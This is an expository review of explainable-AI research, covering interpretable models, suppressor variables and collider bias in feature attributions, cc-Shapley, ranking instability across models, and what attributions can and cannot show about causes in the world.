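Günther and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple. If they are right, this strengthens the case for choosing a simple model in the first place, which Rudin has made since 2019. According to Leonelli's summary in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and come with no formal guarantee of accountability. A simple model such as a points-based scorecard is its own explanation, so an applicant who disputes the explanation is disputing the actual decision.

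A model such as a smooth image classifier can be simple enough to explain but not simple enough to read, and post-hoc methods could be useful for such models. Leonelli makes the more practical objection that Rudin assumed developers could choose an interpretable model. Nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and public bodies already use language models to help with decisions.

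Leonelli's own proposal is to put a readable layer between the language model and the decision. The layer is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with stated probabilities for how each variable depends on those that point to it. In a claim for benefits, the process would run as follows:

1. The language model reads the claim and proposes values for variables such as employment, income, residency and contribution record.
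2. The Bayesian network checks whether the values fit together, and sends the language model back to the text if they don't.
3. The network calculates the probability that the claimant is eligible and keeps a record of each step.
4. A language model puts the result into plain words, and the claimant can challenge any step in the record.

No experiment has tested this design, and Leonelli acknowledges that parts of it are missing. Nobody has a reliable way to translate free text into the network's variables or to turn a language model's output into probabilities the network can use, and the loop in step 2 has no settled stopping rule. Even if these problems were solved, the record would begin after the language model had read the claim. A claimant could see that the system took them to be employed, but not why the language model read their letter that way.

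Guide Labs has gone further and made interpretability a constraint in training Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts hidden words. Madsen and colleagues first labelled over a trillion tokens of text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They then inserted a layer just before the model's output that expresses each token's score as an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. In an invented example, a score of 2.0 for "Arctic" might consist of 1.2 from a concept for cold climates, 0.5 from one for geography and 0.3 from the remainder. Users can also turn a concept up or down and see the output change, because the model uses that layer to compute its answer.

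Rudin's critics often assume that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Guide Labs reports a small, fixed reduction that didn't grow as the company scaled up training about a thousandfold. Its model Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the company's own figures for a model of modest size, and they don't show how much the constraint would reduce accuracy in a frontier model.

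The exact sum also leaves part of the model unexplained. Part of each prediction passes through the remainder, which has no human-readable label. The sum starts from the concept activations, which many layers of an ordinary transformer compute from the text. To find out which words of the prompt activated "cold climates", a user still needs input attribution.

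## Why a feature the model uses may not matter in the world

Even a model simple enough to read may mislead people about the world. Its formula shows which features it relies on, as an accurate attribution does for a model too complex to read. But either model may use a feature only to cancel noise in another feature, and another equally accurate model may rely on different features.

### A feature that only cancels noise

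Suppose a laboratory test gives a reading x₁ = z + d, where z is the strength of a disease signal and d is drift in the measuring device. A sensor records the drift separately, so x₂ = d. The drift is unrelated to who is ill. The best predictor of z is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly.

For a patient with z = 2 and d = 3, the readings are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and the model predicts 2. With a baseline of zero, x₁ scores +5 and x₂ scores −3. Because the model is linear, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these scores, which correctly describe the model. If the sensor for x₂ failed and returned 0, the prediction would rise from 2 to 5, so a deletion test would confirm that the model depends on x₂.

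The feature x₂ is independent of the disease, so knowing x₂ alone wouldn't help a doctor diagnose it. But a doctor could easily misread the −3 as a sign that people with high values of x₂ have less disease. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable because it helps a model suppress noise in other features.

The reading depends on both the disease and the drift, so in a causal diagram the arrows run z → x₁ ← x₂. This makes x₁ a collider, a variable that two arrows point into. Over all patients, x₂ carries no information about z. But among patients with a reading of 5, a drift of 3 means a signal of 2, and a drift of 1 means a signal of 4. Knowing a collider's value creates a statistical association between its causes, which is called collider bias, and the best model has to use this association.

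*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The paper assumes that 15% of patients have diabetes. For a patient with a glucose of 130, this implies a 99% probability of diabetes after 20 units of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 units, and less than 0.1% after 100. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is correct for a patient whose glucose reading is known, but it does not mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

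### Does an important feature have to predict the target?

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues have argued for years that attributions to suppressors are errors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), they propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The drift reading has no such association, so by this standard any method that gives it a nonzero score is wrong. Because the requirement refers only to the data, researchers can generate test datasets in which they know which features could be important.

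Many popular attribution methods can give importance to suppressors, which are features that have no statistical association with the target but help the model cancel noise in other features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that, for linear models, the scores from gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduce to the model's weights. A good model gives suppressors weight, so these methods score them as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies a case in which x₁ contains signal and noise and x₂ contains only noise. If the two noises are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model's weight on x₂ is −0.8 times its weight on x₁.

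Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal Shapley values implies the opposing view, that an attribution should describe the model. The model uses x₂, so on this view a score of zero for x₂ would be false. It would also be dangerous for the engineer who maintains the laboratory device and needs to know that a broken drift sensor will corrupt every diagnosis.

Each side is right about a different question. The engineer needs to know about the −3, whereas a researcher looking for signs of the disease would waste an experiment on x₂. But even for the researcher, the association requirement can exclude features that matter. Suppose two features are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so the requirement, taken literally, rules out both, even though together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe use a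 similar product to argue that scoring features one at a time isn't enough.

It may be best to report both facts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, note that analysts can sort features by combining a model of all the features with a statistical test of each one alone. For the laboratory example, the result might look like this:

| | Associated with the disease | Not associated with the disease |
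| --- | --- | --- |
| The model uses it | Test reading | Drift reading |
| The model doesn't use it | A second test that repeats the first | The patient's room number |

A single attribution score distinguishes the rows at best. It can't distinguish the columns.

### Correcting the scores with causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe's own proposal, cc-Shapley, keeps the Shapley average but changes what it means for the other features to be known. Conditional Shapley values treat them as observed. In cc-Shapley, someone sets them to their values, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and only the feature being scored is observed. Its contribution in the context of a set S of other features is

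E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the target and do(S) means that someone has set the features in S.

In the laboratory example, suppose z and d are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ is the drift itself. To score x₂ in the context of x₁, we imagine that someone forces the reading to 5. A forced reading gives no information about the patient, so learning the drift doesn't change the expected disease signal. The drift alone doesn't change it either, so x₂ scores 0. A reading of 5 alone implies an expected signal of 2.5, because drift accounts for half of the reading's variance. With the drift set to 3, the same reading implies a signal of 2. The score for x₁ is the average of the two, 2.25.

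| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, zero baseline or marginal sampling | 5 | −3 |
| Shapley, conditional sampling | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| cc-Shapley | 2.25 | 0 |
| Each feature alone | 2.5 | 0 |

Conditional sampling reduces the drift's score, but not to zero. The cc-Shapley scores add up to 2.25 although the prediction is 2, so the method does not satisfy completeness.

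Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley score is 0 if the causal diagram has no open path between the feature and the target. Setting a feature only deletes arrows from the diagram, so it can't open a new path. cc-Shapley can also correct the sign of a feature that does matter. In a simulation with ordinary Shapley values, a high body mass index counted as evidence against type 2 diabetes, because the model also used two blood sugar measurements that acted as colliders. With cc-Shapley, it counted as evidence for diabetes, as doctors would expect.

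The main difficulty is that the method requires a known causal diagram. Martin and Haufe inferred the diagram from data in 3,000 simulated linear systems, but the algorithm they used requires linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed. They also assume that no hidden variable influences several of the measured ones. The method doesn't suit images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning, and it requires fitting two models for every feature and context.

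It also differs from SHAP as most people use it, because its formula contains the target rather than the output of a particular model. The scores therefore describe the data. A hospital could use them to study diabetes but not to find out which features its own software relies on.

### Removing correlations before training

Suppression depends on correlated features, so a simpler remedy might be to remove the correlations. Whitening does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated versions of themselves. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, with 16 attribution methods. Their models classified small artificial images by the T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in them, so the researchers knew which pixels were informative.

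When a smoothed background made neighbouring pixels correlated, fewer of the informative pixels were among the highest scoring. Three kinds of whitening almost restored the average to its level for uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied a lot between attribution methods and models. The researchers conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against suppressors.

They also worked through the two-feature case with algebra. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part the others can't predict, gave the suppressor a weight of zero. But on the images, it was one of the two least effective techniques.

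Even the success with two features comes partly from how the columns are defined. In the laboratory example, partial regression replaces the reading x₁ with x₁ − x₂, so the model can ignore the other column. But the prediction still depends on the drift sensor, because its reading is now part of the first column. Whitening also must be done before training, so it can't help explain an existing model.

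### The watermark experiments

In a 2019 study of an image classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. They concluded that the classifier had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether a highlighted watermark shows that a classifier has learned such a shortcut.

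Researchers trained networks on three versions of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, the watermark appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so its presence did not indicate which animal was shown, though a network might still learn to subtract it from the picture. The third had no watermarks.

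The table shows how well the networks did on each kind of test image. The score is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with mostly dogs marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
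| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since their performance dropped when the watermark stopped being informative. If attributions showed what a network has learned, the watermark should have scored much higher for these networks than for the others.

All five attribution methods gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training. When the same pictures had no watermark, the area got roughly average importance. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while the kind of training explained only 2% or 3%.

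Suppression can't be the main explanation either, because the highest scores came from networks trained on images without watermarks. Clark and colleagues think the methods respond mostly to salient parts of an image, meaning those that are bright or sharply outlined. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, also picked out the watermark. When the researchers reversed the number coding so that dark pixels had high values, without changing the picture itself, most of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Most methods also followed brightness in a companion experiment that lightened or darkened whole photographs of animals and vehicles.

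These results cast doubt on the assumption that the attribution is right about the model, but they don't refute it. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect them, and a faithful method should give it some credit. The study also used only the absolute size of the scores. A shortcut should push the prediction consistently towards "dog", and signed scores might have shown that. The study tested only one type of network, with each method's default settings. Still, the results show that a highlighted watermark is not enough evidence that a network uses it as a shortcut.

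If the watermark is only a suppressor, removing it could make the model worse. The networks trained with evenly spread watermarks did equally well on every test, so they needed no correction.

### Different models, different reasons

Two lending models might be equally accurate even though one relies on income and the other on salary. A correct attribution for either model would not show whether income or salary matters more for repayment.

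*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a preprint from March, measures how often accurate models disagree in this way. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is linear, on 24 tabular datasets with three random seeds. It compared their SHAP scores only on test cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. Each case gives ten pairs of models, which makes 93,510 comparisons in all.

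| Models compared | Comparisons | Average rank correlation of SHAP scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tree-based models | 56,106 | 0.676 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression | 37,404 | 0.415 |

The difference of 0.261 is 0.92 standard deviations, which statisticians consider large. Over a third of all pairs had a correlation below 0.5, and on 20 of the datasets about three-quarters of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features. For defendants whom two models both rated at high risk of reoffending, one model relied mainly on prior convictions and the other on age.

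Thackshanaramana's explanation is that trees can represent interactions and linear models can't. In a tree, the SHAP score for education can depend on a person's work experience, while in a linear model it is the same whether the person has one year of experience or thirty.

The size of the gap is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so part of the gap could come from the explanation software. In a test on five datasets that used LIME for every model, the gap shrank to 0.078. Logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate than the trees. In a smaller comparison, two neural networks agreed with each other (0.552) only slightly more than neural networks agreed with trees or linear models (0.509), so the type of model doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

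The paper relies most on a control experiment in which XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. It takes this as proof that randomness in training plays no part. A simpler explanation is that the seed had no effect, because XGBoost's default settings don't use random sampling.

### No perfect ranking of correlated features

Retraining can change a ranking when training does involve chance. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and proves that correlated features make some instability unavoidable. It considers three properties of a feature ranking:

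- Faithful: if a model's attribution scores put one feature above another, so does the ranking.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. To prove this, suppose income has a higher score than the debt-to-income ratio in one model and a lower score in another. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, so it can't be faithful to the second model, where the ratio has the higher score. If the ranking puts the ratio first instead, it can't be faithful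 to the first model.

One list can't match two models that disagree, so the argument depends mainly on the assumption that good models often disagree. The paper argues that they will disagree if training is random and treats the correlated features alike. It also estimates how unequal the features' scores become. For boosted trees, which are trained one after another, a simple version of the theory predicts that the leading feature in a group with a correlation of 0.9 is used 5.3 times as often as the others. In the paper's simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

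The theorem still allows explanations of a single model. A lender with one model in use can rank that model's features faithfully and without ties, and owes applicants at least that. But the ranking can't show that income matters more than the debt ratio in general, because another training run might have reversed their order.

The paper recommends averaging the SHAP scores of many retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference between scores is too small to trust. The average gives a more stable estimate of what such models tend to use, but it may not describe the model that made a particular decision.

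### Reporting only what all good models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) consider the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is below a chosen limit. They take a more cautious approach, ranking one feature above another only if it is more important in every model in the set. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

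One example uses five neural networks trained on data with four features. The true formula treats x₁ and x₂ symmetrically, gives x₃ a smaller role and doesn't use x₄. All five networks were accurate, but for an input with equal values of x₁ and x₂, four ranked x₂ higher and one ranked x₁ higher. The average SHAP scores were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, which suggests a difference that doesn't exist. The network that ranked x₁ higher had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to discount its ranking. The partial order places x₁ and x₂ above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, but doesn't rank x₁ and x₂ against each other.

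Five networks are only a sample, and a sixth might give a different result. For linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check agreement across the whole Rashomon set without training each model separately. The result still depends on the error limit, because a looser limit admits more models and usually leaves fewer statements that hold for all of them. It also depends on the type of model, so agreement among random forests doesn't rule out an equally accurate linear model that relies on other features.

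Agreement among models doesn't rule out suppressors either. In the laboratory example, every model that predicts the disease signal almost perfectly has to subtract the drift. x₂ would therefore matter to the prediction in all the good models, although it has nothing to do with the disease.

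## What it takes to learn about the phenomenon from a model

Scientists who train a model on patients, exchange rates or earthquakes usually want to learn about those things, not about the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that the features a model relies on don't necessarily matter in the phenomenon itself, even if the model never makes a mistake and the attribution is perfect. Scientists often infer that they do matter when the model predicts well and the attribution correctly reports them.

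Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither uses the structure of the phenomenon, which for Oh and Jin means its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. A model that works the way the phenomenon does can therefore get the same results on both tests as one that reaches the same outputs another way. A more detailed explanation doesn't help, because the extra detail is also about the model.

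Some researchers check a heatmap against the regions a radiologist has marked, which seems to test the explanation against the disease itself. Oh and Jin argue that this check supports the explanation only if the model already tracks the disease. If the model uses something else, a faithful heatmap should disagree with the radiologist.

### Three cases, from a visible shortcut to a perfect model

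Oh and Jin test their argument on three cases. One is a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps highlighted the image edges and the left and right markers as well as the lungs. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers, as the maps had indicated.

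The positive and negative images came from different sources, so features of the source predicted the diagnosis. They no longer did at new hospitals, where the networks lost about half their performance. The maps showed a marker and a shadow in the lung in the same way. The researchers could tell which was spurious only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

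Testing at new hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at one of them. Suppose technicians everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that uses posture and a network that uses signs of disease could then make the same predictions on every available image, so their test results would be identical. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish the networks, but the data include no such image. Someone would have to add the disease to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Either step requires knowledge about the disease or the ward that the two tests don't supply. Oh and Jin offer posture only as a potential example, and they don't estimate how often a shortcut holds at every hospital.

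In the remaining case, the model uses no shortcut and is right for every input. Oh and Jin point out that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A scientist whose model shares the phenomenon's mechanism would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because another scientist with equally good test results could have a model with a different mechanism and believe something false.

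This case does less damage to feature attribution than it seems to, because attribution scores aren't meant to describe a model's internal steps. Suppose a seed germinates if it gets light or a hormone, each coded as 0 or 1. One model returns the larger of the two inputs, and another computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The models agree on every seed, so their Shapley values, which depend only on the outputs, are also the same. If "every input" includes seeds that an experimenter has deliberately lit or treated, both models also correctly predict the effect of adding light. That effect is a counterfactual fact, which Oh and Jin count as part of the phenomenon's structure. But ordinary accuracy tests use seeds as researchers find them, so they don't show that a model can predict such effects.

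Developers can build causal knowledge into a model, for example by forcing a network to identify lung damage first and base the diagnosis only on that. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the phenomenon correctly, but they say the developers supplied that knowledge when they chose the design. The constraint can prevent the network from basing the diagnosis on posture, but it doesn't determine how the network carries out each step. The way the network recognises damage, for instance, need not resemble anything in the body.

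### A hypothesis that needs outside support

Oh and Jin allow a weaker conclusion, that the explanation describes one way the phenomenon might work. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies the real cause. Even the weaker conclusion needs outside support, without which the explanation describes only the model. The explanation must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems whose workings are known, or be open to an experimental test.

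Oh and Jin draw on Sullivan, whose *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates the distinction with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter stand for two groups of people on a checkerboard. A counter moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no counter moves just because it is in a local minority. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. Researchers need evidence about why people in a real city move before they can claim that such preferences segregated it. They obtained some limited evidence of this kind only years later.

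Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, because the evidence is what links a model to its target. She argues that link uncertainty limits our understanding of a phenomenon more than the model's opacity does. Nobody needs to know which programming language runs Schelling's model to learn about segregation from it. She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

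| What the network predicts | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon | What a scientist can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Why some moles need a biopsy, and perhaps new visual signs to investigate |
| Future illnesses, from medical records | Partial, because the network seems to track doctors' decisions to order tests as well as disease | Patterns that may be worth a clinical study |
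| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Very weak, because the network uses grooming and photographic conventions | Nothing about the hormonal origins that its developers hoped to support |

The network for sexual orientation distinguished gay from straight men with a score of 91% when given five photographs of each person, but its good predictions did not make up for the missing link between the model and the phenomenon.

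The comparison supports Sullivan's claim that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. The melanoma network has a strong link because dermatologists had already done the relevant research. If a network uses an unfamiliar sign, researchers need to identify it before they can look for evidence about it. Sullivan's account requires some high-level knowledge of how a model works, and she says saliency maps can help rule out models that rely on proxies. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that transparency matters more when there is greater inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion.

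Another reply, which Oh and Jin take from the philosopher Juan Durán, draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a model has an excellent record, a doctor may be justified in believing its diagnosis without knowing how it works. Oh and Jin agree, but only about predictions. A record of correct diagnoses supports the claim "this patient has the disease", but it doesn't test the claim "this feature causes the disease". To defend the causal claim, a reliabilist would need a record of correct causal claims, which researchers could build only through experiments.

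### Faithful to what?

Watson (2022) argues in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that researchers who demand faithful explanations often fail to say whether the explanation should be faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. He thinks the dispute between marginal and conditional scores disappears once both sides recognise that each kind of score is faithful to a different target.

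Watson also describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care improved their chances. An attribution that shows asthma lowering the predicted risk is faithful to the network and to the hospital records, but it would be a bad guide to how asthma affects pneumonia patients or to who can safely go home.

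There are at least three possible targets: the model, the statistical pattern in the data, and the causes behind that pattern. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* how to learn about the pattern from the model. They distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and may want to know how it behaves on impossible inputs. A scientist trusts the model enough to learn from it, and so should ask only about properties that the phenomenon also has.

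### Starting from a question about the data

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the scientific question instead of from an explanation method. They illustrate their five steps with an imagined researcher who uses real data on students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20:

1. Turn the question into a property of the data distribution. The researcher wants to know how language and mathematics skills are related, so she asks what mathematics grade to expect at each Portuguese grade. In symbols this is E[Y | Xₚ], where Y is the mathematics grade and Xₚ the Portuguese grade.
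2. Check that a perfect model could answer the question. A model that minimises squared error perfectly returns the expected mathematics grade given all the features. Averaging its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer.
3. Choose a descriptor, which is a calculation that gives the right answer for the perfect model and nearly the right answer for a model close to it. Here the descriptor is that average, called conditional partial dependence.
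4. Estimate the descriptor from the available data. Few students have any particular grade, so the researcher adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points, on the assumption that grades are noisy by about that much.
5. Quantify the error. Some of it comes from using an imperfect model and some from averaging over a limited number of students.

Step 2 can rule out a question before anyone computes a score. For example, a perfect model trained only to predict the most likely class outputs that class without its probability, so a doctor can't use it to learn how much a symptom raises the risk of disease.

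The researcher's neural network has a mean squared error of 8.9 on test data, compared with 16.0 for a straight line fitted to the Portuguese grade alone. Her estimates are fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but much less certain outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model. The combined confidence interval also depends on the untestable assumption that the training procedure would produce the perfect model on average. She also had to reuse data to estimate how much the results vary, which may make the intervals too narrow.

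In this example, one could simply average the students' actual mathematics grades. A model is more useful when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or has not happened yet. It can estimate the outcome for cases that fall between the measured ones, but it is unreliable for cases unlike any in the training data.

### What partial dependence estimates

Partial dependence is the average prediction at a given value of one feature. The ordinary version sets that feature to the same value for everyone and leaves their other features unchanged. The conditional version averages only over people who have that value.

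Suppose the best model predicts a student's mathematics grade as 8 + 2P + 4S, where P is 1 for a high Portuguese grade and S is 1 for a student who studies a lot. Half the students have high Portuguese grades, and 75% of them study a lot, compared with 25% of the others.

| | Low Portuguese grade | High Portuguese grade | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary partial dependence | 8 + 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 10 | 8 + 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 12 | 2 |
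| Conditional partial dependence | 8 + 0 + 4 × 0.25 = 9 | 8 + 2 + 4 × 0.75 = 13 | 4 |

The conditional version answers the researcher's question. Students with high Portuguese grades do get 4 points more in mathematics on average, partly because more of them study a lot. The figure is an association, so it doesn't tell a school what would happen if it offered tutoring in Portuguese. The same data are compatible with several answers:

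- If study time influences both grades and nothing else does, tutoring that raised a student from low to high in Portuguese would raise the mathematics grade by 2 points. Study time would stay the same.
- If good readers study more because they find textbooks easier, the tutoring would also increase study time. The total effect would be 4 points.
- If the Portuguese grade only reflects a talent that is missing from the data and that helps with mathematics too, the tutoring might have no effect on mathematics.

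The school would need a tutoring experiment or reliable causal assumptions to choose between these answers. A better model would not help, because 8 + 2P + 4S is already the best prediction in all three cases.

Ordinary partial dependence gives the causal effect if the model predicts the expected outcome perfectly and the other features meet the backdoor criterion. This criterion requires that the other features block every non-causal path between the feature and the outcome, and that none of them is an effect of the feature. In the example, only the first answer meets it. The criterion is defined on a causal diagram, so the analyst has to know or assume one.

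Ordinary partial dependence is therefore sometimes the right tool for a causal question, even though Freiesleben and colleagues consider marginal sampling inadequate for questions about association. They also list other routes to causal claims, such as training on data that include experiments, with a method that looks for relationships that stay the same when conditions change.

This approach is hardest to apply to images. A scientist's question might concern tumours or clouds, whereas the model's features are pixels. Someone has to translate between the two before they can express the question as a property of the data.

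### Redundant features can still be causes

Conditional importance is how much worse the best possible prediction gets when one feature is unavailable and all the others are known. In the student example, losing the Portuguese grade raises the expected squared error by 0.75, and losing study time raises it by 3. The Portuguese grade would reduce the error by 4 if it were the only feature, but study time supplies most of the same information.

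Analysts can approximate conditional importance without retraining by shuffling a feature only among cases with similar values for the other features. With squared error, this gives the Portuguese grade an importance of 1.5, twice the true value, because shuffling replaces the grade with a random plausible one rather than the best guess.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses a chain of causes, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, to show how Shapley values differ from conditional importance. X₁ has a variance of 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with a variance of 1, so Y has a variance of 4. Knowing X₁ alone reduces the expected squared error by 1, X₂ alone by 2 and X₃ alone by 3.

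Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ don't help predict Y, because they affect Y only through X₃. But X₁ still gets a positive Shapley value if each set of features is scored by the accuracy it makes possible. X₁ adds 1 in the two orders where it comes first and 0 in the other four, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

| Feature | Reduction in error when known alone | Shapley value | Reduction when the others are known | Change in Y if someone raises the feature by 1 |
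| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| X₂ | 2 | 5/6 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃ | 3 | 11/6 | 1 | 1 |

A laboratory that only wants to predict Y can stop measuring X₁ and X₂, but the Shapley values don't show this. A doctor who wants to change Y needs the last column, where all three features have the same effect. If X₁ is a diet and X₃ a hormone level, the diet may be the only one the doctor can easily change, yet its conditional importance is zero.

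The arrows could also point the other way. Y might be a disease that affects X₃, which affects X₂, which affects X₁. With suitable coefficients and noise, the reversed chain produces the same distribution of data, because all the variables are normally distributed and the relationships are linear. The first three columns of scores would stay the same, but every entry in the last column would become 0.

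Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the smallest contribution a feature makes across all orders, instead of the average. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the chain, which matches the conditional importance. The match depends on a condition they call null monotonicity, under which a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The drift reading from the laboratory example violates this condition, so its smallest contribution is zero even though the best model depends on it. Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition for prediction problems by assuming, among other things, that the target doesn't influence any feature. Medical data often violate this assumption, because diseases cause symptoms and change test results.

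### A hypothesis about antibiotics

In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues published a study of antibiotics in which an explanation led to a testable hypothesis. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict whether a compound would act against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. For promising compounds, they then used a search algorithm to look for a small part of the molecule that the model would predict to be active by itself. Such a part is approximately a sufficient set, with atoms and bonds as the features.

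Each fragment suggested that other molecules containing it might also be antibiotics. The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active compounds were more common in the classes defined by the fragments. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a later review, says that the fragments led to the discovery of the new class. It contrasts this discovery with that of halicin, an antibiotic that Stokes and colleagues had found using a model without such explanations. Halicin shows that a prediction and a laboratory test can be enough to find an antibiotic. The fragments added a claim about a whole class of molecules, which gave chemists a reason to test related compounds together.

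The experiments established that the compounds kill bacteria and work in mice. Further laboratory work suggested that they kill bacteria by disrupting the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. The fragments couldn't have shown this, because the model was trained only on the structures of molecules and whether they were active. Finding many active compounds in a class also doesn't prove that their shared fragment is responsible. To test that, chemists would compare molecules that contain the fragment with similar molecules that lack it.
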